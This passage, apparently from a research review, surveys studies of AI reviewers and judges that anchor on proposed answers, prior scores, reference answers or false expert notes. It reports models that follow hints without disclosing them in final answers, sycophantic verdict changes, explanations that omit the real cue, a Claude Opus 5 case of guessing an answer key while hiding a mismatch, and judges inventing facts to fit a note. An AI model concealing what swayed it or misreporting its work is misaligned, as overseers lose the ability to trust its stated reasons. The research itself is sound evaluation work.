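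The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's other method counted any phrase such as "the professor said", and a panel of models judged only the remaining cases. The acknowledgment rate for the professor was 97 per cent with this method and 54 per cent with the stricter judge. The tested models seem to have mentioned the professor almost every time, but then often argued for the answer as if the professor's view had not mattered. A person who writes "my colleague suspects melanoma, but I have formed my own view" may be doing the same thing.

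Because of this, comparing Anthropic's 25 per cent in 2025 with the 90 per cent in 2026 would be a poor way to measure progress. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, went from 39 per cent in the first to 75 per cent in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

### Whether newer models switch less or disclose more

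Comparisons within one study are safer. Young tested an older and a newer model from each of two families, DeepSeek and Qwen. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same data to compare the reasoning with the final answer the user sees. The last column gives the share of switches where keywords about the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

| Model, tested March 2026 | Switched to the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | Mentioned only in the reasoning |
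|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (older) | 41% | 75% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (newer) | About 30% | 90% | 93% |
| QwQ-32B (older) | 37% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (newer) | 45% | 68% | 20% |

In both families, the newer model disclosed more in its reasoning. It switched answers less often in one family and more often in the other. The newer DeepSeek model, however, disclosed far less in its final answers.

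Across all 12 models, 55 per cent of switches left a trace of the hint only in the reasoning, 32 per cent in both the reasoning and the final answer, and 12 per cent in neither. The open model GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 hints without mentioning any of them in its final answers, though its reasoning contained relevant keywords in 93 per cent of those cases. The keyword test is crude because it counted ordinary words such as "evaluation" and "consistent", but false matches are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An organisation that stores only the verdict and its explanation would lose most of the evidence that a hint was used.

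How often commercial models change their verdicts depends on how the user disagrees. Huang and Zhang (October 2026) gave eleven of them 240 short moral scenarios and had the user respond after each verdict. When the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than with the remark deleted, compared with 2.9 points for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without stating another, the increase was 4.0 points for Sonnet 5 and 15.2 for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed, while GPT-5 mini's rose 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite verdict.

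Anthropic described Sonnet 5 in June 2026 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. Even if that is true on Anthropic's own tests, it may not predict how the model reviews a proposed answer, because a proposal is closer to a stated opinion than to a vague challenge. Huang and Zhang did not treat the consensus answers to the moral scenarios as the truth, so these shifts are not necessarily errors.

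Reasoning usually makes models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but not always. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six older models with and without written reasoning. On questions that the models had answered correctly, reasoning cut the rate at which Qwen-2.5-7B followed a professor's wrong suggestion from 84 to 21 per cent, but raised the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 16 to 25 per cent. Some models that still followed a suggestion when reasoning gave arguments for it that contained calculation errors or invented facts.

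### Judges whose explanations omit the cue

An LLM judge usually explains its verdict briefly, and people may rely on the explanation to decide whether the verdict is fair. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether such explanations mention an irrelevant cue that changed the verdict.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labelled each text with a sentence such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label than when the second text had it.

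| Favoured label and its rival | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human, not unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human, not language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

Calling the author a human expert had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 per cent of the time when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44 per cent when the labels were reversed. With only 100 pairs, the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance. They may also understate the labels' influence, because verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out.

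No explanation mentioned a label. The judges attributed their verdicts to qualities such as clarity and completeness, even though the same texts had those qualities when they reached the opposite verdict.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about anchoring. The labels described who wrote a text and when, but did not propose a verdict. The prompt also asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which encourages the judge to comment on little besides the text. A judge that wrote out its full reasoning might have mentioned the labels. However, many grading systems record short explanations of this kind.

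### When following a hint is reasonable

Collins's objection about people who follow AI advice applies to these models too, since the experimenters don't tell them that the professor is wrong.

Bayes' rule supports the objection in some cases. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent, the suggested option 20 per cent and the other two options 10 per cent each. If the professor names the right answer 85 per cent of the time and each wrong option 5 per cent of the time, the suggested option rises to

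(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81,

and the model should switch. If the suggestion comes from an unsure user who is right 40 per cent of the time and picks each wrong option 20 per cent of the time, the suggested option rises only to 33 per cent. The model's own answer stays ahead at 50 per cent, so switching would be a mistake.

Young's hints were always wrong, so the experiment could record harmful switches but no helpful ones. The hint about the leaked answer key also included an instruction to use the information, so the model may sometimes have switched because it was following that instruction. High switching rates in such tests therefore don't prove that a model weighs advice badly. A model has less reason to defer to its own earlier answer, since that answer adds little to what the model already knows.

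Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems with known answers, so they could tell some good switches from bad ones. When the user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, it was about 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and was about 16 points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. The switching rate alone would make both models look sycophantic, although only Haiku was being misled.

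The explanations are still misleading despite this objection. A reviewer who sensibly relied on a professor can say so. If the reviewer instead attributes the conclusion to the facts of the case, the reader will count the professor's opinion twice, once from the professor and once from the reviewer, however good the professor is.

### Why stated reasons cannot show that a review was independent

A reviewer who followed a proposed answer can write the same reasons as one who reached that answer alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a hint changes the model's answer directly while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never acknowledges the hint. A hint could also steer a model towards true but one-sided reasons, as selective accessibility would in people.

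If swayed reviewers seldom disclose a proposal's influence, a review that doesn't mention it is only weak evidence of independence. Suppose 100 reviews agree with a proposal that swayed half of them. If swayed reviewers disclose the influence 25 per cent of the time, 37.5 swayed reviews don't mention it, along with the 50 independent ones. A review that doesn't mention it therefore has a 43 per cent chance of having been swayed, compared with 50 per cent for all the reviews. With a disclosure rate of 90 per cent, the chance falls to 9 per cent.

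High disclosure rates would therefore make stated reasons useful, but the rate for one model and hint is a poor guide to the rate for another. In Young's data, rates ranged from 14 per cent, for Step-3.5-Flash following its supposed earlier answer, to 98 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale following the leaked answer key. Tests that use wrong hints may also overstate disclosure. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A model that reaches the right answer may not have needed the hint, which could explain part of that gap. Still, most proposals in ordinary work are right, and in those cases a reader is likely to mistake a repeated answer for independent confirmation.

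*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites research showing that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Anthropic similarly describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does. A long calculation that a model can't do in one step has to appear in its reasoning. But a model given a proposed answer doesn't need that reasoning, because it can copy the answer and write the argument afterwards.

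Even without a planted hint, a model's explanation can describe work the model never did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a cube-folding puzzle in which the model guessed in its private reasoning that B was the typical answer to such puzzles, but claimed in its reply to the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges. In another case, the model calculated 3,300, found that this wasn't among the options, and tried to guess the answer key. It then left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found explanations this misleading in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, although its review of the model's training also highlighted overconfident answers that the reasoning didn't support.

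Stated reasons are still worth reading because a reader can sometimes check them. If a reviewer gives a valid proof or finds the line where a calculation goes wrong, it doesn't matter whether a proposal prompted the discovery. A reader can't check judgments such as "clearer" or "more complete" this way. To find out whether the proposal affected them, someone has to repeat the review without it or with a different proposal.

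## Language-model graders shown an earlier score

It is easy to repeat a review with and without a proposed answer when the reviewer is a language model, because the first review doesn't carry over to the second. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, did this with LLM judges that score written work. They had revision loops in mind, where one model writes a text, another grades it, and anything below a pass mark goes back for rewriting. The software may leave the old score in the prompt when the second model grades the new version.

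The graders scored texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added a notice that the text was a revision. The third added the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random "prior score" from 0 to just under 4. The prior score was always a fail because a text that had passed would not come back for grading.

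GPT-5.2 wrote the 20 texts, which were meant to be competent but not exceptional. Five were summaries, five were pieces of code to review, five were pieces of creative writing and five were factual answers. Each text stayed the same across prompts, so the prior score carried no information about its quality. Eight models graded every text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperature settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. About 185,000 of the 192,000 attempted evaluations produced a usable score.

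### Lower scores and fewer passes

The table compares the third prompt with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
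| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell significantly in seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in score ran from −0.054 to 0.038. Its rise in pass rate could also be due to chance. The intervals account for the small number of texts by not treating 100 gradings of one text as 100 separate texts. Claude's interval was wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because its shift varied greatly from text to text.

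A small drop in the average score can lower the pass rate more than a large one if many texts are close to the pass mark. Gemma's average fell much less than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its pass rate fell more.

The effect was weakest on code, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. Some of the fall elsewhere could be a ceiling effect, because a text that scores nearly 5 has little room to go up. But in 60 pairings of a model and a text, the average score on the first prompt was between 3 and 4.5, and scores fell in 50 of these. The average fall across all 60 was 0.23. Since every prior score was a fail, the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the grade.

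The graders weren't told that the prior score was random. A failing score for an earlier draft is some evidence that the writer is weak, so marking the text down slightly could be reasonable. But a grader using the score as evidence should mark a text down more after a 1.0 than after a 3.9.

### Whether the value of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this by looking at the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing. Without the metadata, the model gave a 93 per cent probability to a score beginning with 5 and 7 per cent to one beginning with 4. With the metadata, the probability of a score beginning with 4 was almost 100 per cent, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision notice and to 4.36 with the full metadata.

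The presence of the metadata therefore mattered more than the value of the score. An anchoring index could miss this effect entirely, because high and low prior scores both lowered the grade. However, the probabilities cover only the first digit, so they wouldn't show a change from 4.2 to 4.6.

GPT-4.1 responded differently to another text, a summary about relativity, where its score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score. If that relationship is a straight line, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the summary's score by about 0.8 points, while one of 3.9 barely lowered it. So the value of the prior score can matter a great deal on one text and very little on another. Of three Llama models given a similar test, the smallest showed a weaker version of the creative-writing pattern, and the other two hardly responded to the metadata.

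The third prompt also included the attempt number, unlike the second, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the prior score alone. A grader might mark down a fourth attempt regardless of the third one's score. The attempt number for the relativity summary was always 2, so the rise of 0.27 per point must come from the prior score. To explain the rest of the drop, researchers would need to test a prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

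### Compliance messages with known answers

The scored texts had no correct grade, so Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 rejudged the 222 messages that the other model had mislabelled. It corrected 48 of them (21.62 per cent) when it couldn't see the old label and 25 (11.26 per cent) when it could. A revision notice without the label made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 repeated the other model's mistake for 66 per cent of the messages even when it couldn't see the old label, and for 82 per cent when it could.

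For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label shown on 17 (10.18 per cent). Random variation can't explain most of these switches, because the total number of answers matching the wrong label rose from 25 to 41.

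Every label in these tests was wrong, so the tests couldn't show how often a correct label would fix a wrong answer. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right about 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the older model it was checking. If it had seen the older model's actual labels, it would have lost 23 of its corrections to that model's errors, but it might also have fixed some of its own 52 mistakes on messages the older model got right. Total accuracy would have risen if it had fixed more than 23. A company that wants a second model to find the first one's errors would still lose about half of the corrections.

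### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the metadata, then with it.

| Added instruction | Score for the relativity summary | Wrong labels corrected | Correct judgments flipped to the wrong label |
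|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 → 3.82 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.50 → 4.04 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 4.3% |

Neither instruction narrowed the gap between the summary's scores with and without the metadata. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap from 0.43 to 0.63 points, because it raised the score only when the metadata was absent. The warning raised both scores and left a gap of 0.46. But the warning stopped the score from varying with the prior score, so it would have seemed to work in a test that compared only high and low prior scores.

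The warning worked better on the compliance messages. On the 219 that the older model had labelled correctly, accuracy was 74.4 per cent with or without the wrong label. But on the other 222, seeing the old label still reduced corrections by about a quarter. Step-by-step reasoning produced more corrections than the plain prompt, but also more mistakes on messages the older model had got right. The higher correction rate may therefore come partly from disagreeing with the old label more often in general.

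These results come from one model, and the scoring test used a single text. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt rather than relying on the model to ignore it.

### How the effect could build up in a revision loop

Kapetanovic and colleagues graded fixed texts in single calls and did not run a live loop, where the effect could build up. Suppose a grader passes a certain text 60 per cent of the time when it sees no prior score, and 45 per cent of the time when it sees a failing one. If the rounds are independent and rewriting leaves the quality unchanged, the chance of failing three times in a row is

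0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 per cent

when the software hides old scores, and

0.4 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 12.1 per cent

when it shows them from the second round on. One unlucky score would make further failures more likely, and every needless rewrite could damage a good text.

A grader may still need to know what faults were found earlier to check that the writer fixed them. The software could give the grader the list of requested changes without the score, much as a pathology laboratory could pass on a patient's history without the first diagnosis. The list might also influence the grader, but the grader can check each item against the text.

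### Verdicts on earlier items in the same conversation

Some systems grade many items in one conversation to save money, so each new item follows the model's verdicts on earlier ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item alone and after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed. The experiment took 84,088 calls.

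The earlier exchanges changed the model's most common answer in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 29 per cent for code, 11 per cent for comments and 6 per cent for meals. Five exchanges had about as much effect as fifty. The effect was more than twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied when it judged them alone. In a smaller test of two models, earlier trivia questions changed the verdicts on code much less than earlier judgments did.

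Temkit concludes that a history of verdicts pulls models towards "no", but some of the paper's own figures show the opposite. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code without a history, it gave "yes" an average probability of only 13 per cent. That probability rose after histories of mostly "yes" and after histories of mostly "no". Since the model became more lenient after mostly "no" verdicts, it wasn't anchored on them. Perhaps the bad code in the earlier exchanges made the next piece look better by comparison.

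The paper also reports that models answered "no" steadily more often as they judged 21 items in a row. But the items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, so a perfect grader would have produced the same pattern.

The results for code also seem to conflict with those of Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found the weakest effect for code. One possible reason is that Temkit asked whether code was "production-ready", a vague standard. Five human annotators agreed poorly on which pieces of code were borderline. Temkit's main recommendation, to start a new conversation for each item, still holds because it removes the influence of earlier verdicts in either direction.

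Something similar can happen within a single item. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that when a model scores several qualities of an essay in one call, the scores reflect a common impression of the essay. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved this overlap.

### When the supplied score is correct

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave graders correct scores. The graders rated 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, and the researchers compared these ratings with the rounded average of scores from two to four human specialists. Llama-3.1-405B matched the specialists' score 84 per cent of the time when the prompt included it, compared with 64 per cent otherwise. Accuracy also rose in all six settings the researchers selected for two smaller models.

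When the researchers tried all four scores on every paper, the graders' final score matched the supplied one in 32 per cent of cases, so they were not simply copying it. A grader that ignored the supplied score would match it 25 per cent of the time, since one of the four scores always equals its own. Most of the papers deserved about a 3, so the graders may have been influenced more by a plausible score than by an implausible one.

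The written reviews changed along with the scores. When the specialists' score raised a grade that had been too low, the review usually became more positive. When it lowered a grade that had been too high, the review said less about novelty but still covered only about a quarter of the weaknesses the specialists had pointed out. The corrected grade would therefore be little help to an author using the review to improve the paper.

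### Right and wrong reference answers

Many graders receive a *reference answer*, a correct answer or model solution to compare with the work. It is also a proposed answer, but graders are instructed to follow it.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference helps LLM judges. They collected 1,200 model answers to questions in maths, reasoning and finance, and had three analysts mark each one. They report the judges' agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

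A correct reference helped most when the judge couldn't answer the question on its own. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions the model had answered correctly, and from 0.21 to 0.67 on questions it had got wrong. The analysts had seen the same references, which may account for a little of the gain.

Giving judges a wrong reference was worse than giving them none. On questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that contained a planted error. A reference taken from a different question did no harm, and agreement was 0.50. The planted errors mostly led judges to mark correct answers as wrong.

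A judge can also write its own reference, but this helps only if the judge gets the answer right. When GPT-4o had to choose the better of two answers, its own reference raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer, and lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it could not. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that judges penalised correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written maths and reasoning references in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, were wrong or inconsistent.

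Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared how models mark when given no solution, a correct solution or a false one. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The researchers made the false solutions by having a model change the correct answer, for example by multiplying it by ten or reversing its sign. The models' average mark differed from the human one by 12.7 per cent of the available marks without a solution, 8.3 per cent with the correct solution and 31.6 per cent with a false one. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks.

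The prompt told the models to mark strictly against the supplied solution, so some of these errors came from following instructions. The models still ranked good answers above bad ones fairly well. Their rank correlation with the human marks was 0.77, compared with 0.85 when they had no solution.

Even the correct solution made some marking too rigid. All five models gave full marks to 2 wrong answers, down from 13, but they all gave zero to 12 fully correct answers, up from 9. Some of these correct answers differed from the solution only in rounding or wording.

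### Graders that ignore the reference

In other experiments, graders followed references too little. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and told 13 graders to mark by it. Accuracy meant accepting answers that matched the wrong reference and rejecting those that didn't. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1 to 77.1 per cent when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points.

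The grader's prior knowledge may explain the difference from the physics results. A model that has learned a scientific fact can recognise an absurd reference, but it would have to redo a calculation to notice an answer ten times too large. However, a grader can still follow a wrong reference when it knows the right answer. *AlignBench* (2023) describes a case in which GPT-4 graded according to a reference answer that wrongly gave Japan instead of India, although it answered India when asked directly.

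GPT-5's tendency to follow the reference is useful when the reference is more up to date than the model's training data, but it would be harmful when the answer key contains a mistake. A grader could avoid having to choose between following and overriding the reference by marking against it and reporting possible errors separately. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges detect a wrong reference unprompted and mark the answer correctly anyway.

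### Tasks with many acceptable answers

References are less useful when many answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on correct work and on incorrect work. Guessing gives 0.5. On questions with one right answer, judges scored 0.65 without help and 0.92 with a reference. When they checked summaries of articles, they scored 0.57 without help, 0.55 with a reference summary and 0.77 with the article itself. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the reference led judges to reject correct sentences.

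Adding a reference answer can also change scores without clearly improving them. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a sample answer labelled as worth 5 out of 5, which changed between 35 and 49 per cent of five models' scores on two collections of answers. Some of these changes may be corrections, but just listing the scoring guide from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed over 20 per cent of GPT-4o's scores on the same answers.

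A study by Yeadon and colleagues shows how models' marks can move closer to human marks without the grading improving. The models gave essays an average of 52 out of 100 when marking blind, while human markers gave 66. After the models saw a marking guide and five sets of sample essays with their human marks, their average rose to 64 and their typical error fell from 13 marks to 3. But their ranking of the essays still had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The models had learned roughly what mark to give, which brought them close to the human marks because most of those were similar. The human markers hardly agreed with one another on the ranking either, so we can't tell from these essays whether any of the rankings was right.

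Incomplete references mostly cause judges to reject correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but judges often needed to check the facts elsewhere when an answer didn't match.

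## A tool-using AI judge told that the work had already been reviewed

A judge that can check the facts itself should rely less on an answer it is given. Developers increasingly use such judges to grade *agents*, language models that carry out tasks such as fixing software or reorganising files. The judge reads the agent's *trajectory*, a record of every step the agent took. The judge can also use tools to run code, query a database, open files or search the web before deciding whether the agent succeeded.

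Early results suggested that tools help AI judges. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the first judge to use them did far better than one that saw only the finished output, and it matched human evaluators on 55 programming tasks. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tools raised two models' scores as judges by about 13 points out of 100. One of the models improved further with more rounds of tool use.

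Those tests did not tell the judge what to conclude. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to the judge's prompt, telling it that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet. In other cases, they told it that the expert had found that the agent met all of them. The judge could still inspect everything the agent had done, and it had instructions to investigate before giving a verdict.

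### Correct verdicts that the note overturned

Brown and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model judged about 980 trajectories from five datasets with known outcomes. It assessed each trajectory three times without the note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then ran the model three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The table gives the harmful flip rate, here the share of correct majority verdicts that became wrong with the note.

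| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File tasks | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command-line tasks | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |

The paper's headline figure, that the note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts, matches Opus 4.7's average over the five datasets. The 77 per cent for Qwen3-235B is less certain because it comes from only 47 verdicts, of which 36 were overturned. Sonnet 4.6's low rates on software fixes and command-line tasks may also be misleading, because it was the agent in both datasets and may have favoured its own work as a judge.

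Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist the note better when success is easier to check, as it is for software fixes that come with tests. The figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the four judges, the rate was 22 per cent for software fixes and 21 per cent for web research, where the evidence is often scattered or inaccessible. It was highest, at 50 per cent, for database tasks, which a judge can often check with a few queries.

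Some verdicts would have changed in a repeat even without the note. If a judge reaches the right verdict on a trajectory 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three runs will still be wrong about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers did not repeat the three runs without the note, so they can't subtract these changes. Random variation is unlikely to explain overturn rates near 40 per cent over hundreds of trajectories. It matters more for a weaker note, in which a reviewer admitted only skimming the work and thought the agent might not have finished. That note overturned 11 per cent of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31 per cent for the expert's note.

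False notes of failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success did. On web research, they overturned 53 per cent of correct passes, while false notes of success overturned 14 per cent of correct fails. Software fixes were the only exception, with false notes of failure overturning 21 per cent and false notes of success 36 per cent. One possible reason for the usual pattern is that a single missed fault is enough to fail a task, so a judge that has found no fault can't be sure that the expert didn't find one. Finding a definite fault, however, gives the judge good grounds to reject a claim that everything is fine.

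### A migration that the judge verified and then failed

In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customers to a table. The judge that saw no note counted 200 new rows and checked that their ID numbers ran from 60 to 259. It confirmed that the fax field was empty and that every customer had the right support representative. It also compared several records with the original data. It passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99.

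When given a note that an expert had verified the agent's failure, the same model ran much the same checks and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then counted the rows again to reconcile its findings with the expert's claim, and again found 200. In its final explanation, it acknowledged strong evidence of success but ended, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It judged the work a failure with a confidence of 0.70.

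If we treat these confidences as probabilities, the note lowered the odds of success from 99:1 to 3:7, a factor of 231. For that shift to be justified, an expert who caught every failed migration could mark at most 1 in 231 successful ones as failed. The judge had no evidence that the expert was that accurate.

However, the judges' confidence may often be too high, since even without a note they were wrong about a quarter of the time. A judge that started out 75 per cent confident could reasonably drop to 30 per cent if the expert wrongly failed one good migration in seven. This is a weak defence of the drop here, because the judge had checked the requirements directly and found nothing wrong.

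Unlike the text-only judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested, this judge stated why it changed its verdict, so a person who read its explanation would see the problem.

### Whether investigating more helps

When the note was present, the two Claude judges made harmful flips more often in runs with more turns (rounds of reasoning and tool use). The correlation was 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6. The open-weight judges made harmful flips less often in longer runs, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B.

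Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem. But the judges decided how long to investigate, so these weak correlations can't show what extra investigation does. Difficult cases probably take longer and are also easier to flip. A judge may also keep checking because its evidence conflicts with the note, as in the migration. Differences between datasets could contribute too, since software fixes made up over half of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and it almost never flipped on them. If it also judged them in fewer turns, longer runs would show more flips even if the extra turns did no harm.

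Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning effort directly in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, though they tested agents that act for a user rather than judges. In one task, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight reservation under a certain name. The search displayed one reservation but reported two matches. Across 16 such tasks, GPT-OSS-120B looked at the second record in under 10 per cent of runs at low effort and over 90 per cent at high effort. At high effort, it went ahead without asking the user in under 5 per cent of runs. More effort helped that model in tasks where no expert had told it what to conclude.

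### Over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation

To find out how the note changed verdicts, Brown and colleagues compared each flipped run with the same judge's run without the note. They sorted the harmful flips into three types.

In *over-trust*, the judge finds the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion, but still gives the verdict in the note. The migration is a clear case. A less clear one involved an agent that had to name five musical instruments in a museum. It called one a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge found this out both with and without the note, but it passed the work in two of the three runs without the note and in none with it. A strict human grader might also have rejected the answer.

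*Hallucination* means that the judge invents a fact or requirement to support the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files into the right folders by size. It then speculated that the agent had worked on a backup copy and that the official check would be run on a different location. In fact, the agent had worked in the folder under evaluation.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops when it finds the first sign that the note is right. In one example, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made its own tables with 12 rows instead. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25 per cent complete. When the note described the work as complete, the judge stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30 and rated it 95 per cent complete.

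A panel of three language models, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, assigned the types by majority vote, with Opus 4.7's choice used when all three disagreed. The panel's input was the task, the note, the correct outcome and both runs. It classified 67 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips as over-trust, and 75 per cent of Opus's. The open-weight judges' flips were more evenly divided among the three types. The sample also included ratings of qualities such as the agent's reasoning, for which there was no independent correct answer.

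Three people checked the panel by classifying 97 harmful flips without seeing its labels. All the flips were in verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded. The people's majority labels were 73 per cent over-trust, 18 per cent under-investigation and 9 per cent hallucination. The panel matched these labels 74 per cent of the time, but calling every flip over-trust would have matched 73 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 alone matched only 34 per cent. The panel also labelled 26 flips as hallucination, compared with 9 for the people. The human labels are therefore better evidence than the panel's that over-trust is the most common type.

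*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes similar behaviour when a tool returns corrupted information. Agents sometimes questioned the information and even mentioned the correct value, but still answered with the corrupted one. Better tools can't prevent this kind of error, because the model already has what it needs to answer correctly.

Brown and colleagues tentatively compare the Claude judges' over-trust to sycophancy, which some studies have found to increase with model size. But they acknowledge that four judges are too few to separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of which company trained it.

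### How reliable the note would have to be

The note always contradicted the judge, so it was wrong whenever the judge was right. The same was true of the colleagues' diagnoses in the dermatopathology trial. A real expert's note would often agree with the judge and would sometimes correct a mistake. Brown and colleagues also counted how often the judge changed a wrong verdict to a right one after seeing the note, which allows a rough estimate of when following such notes would improve the judge's accuracy.

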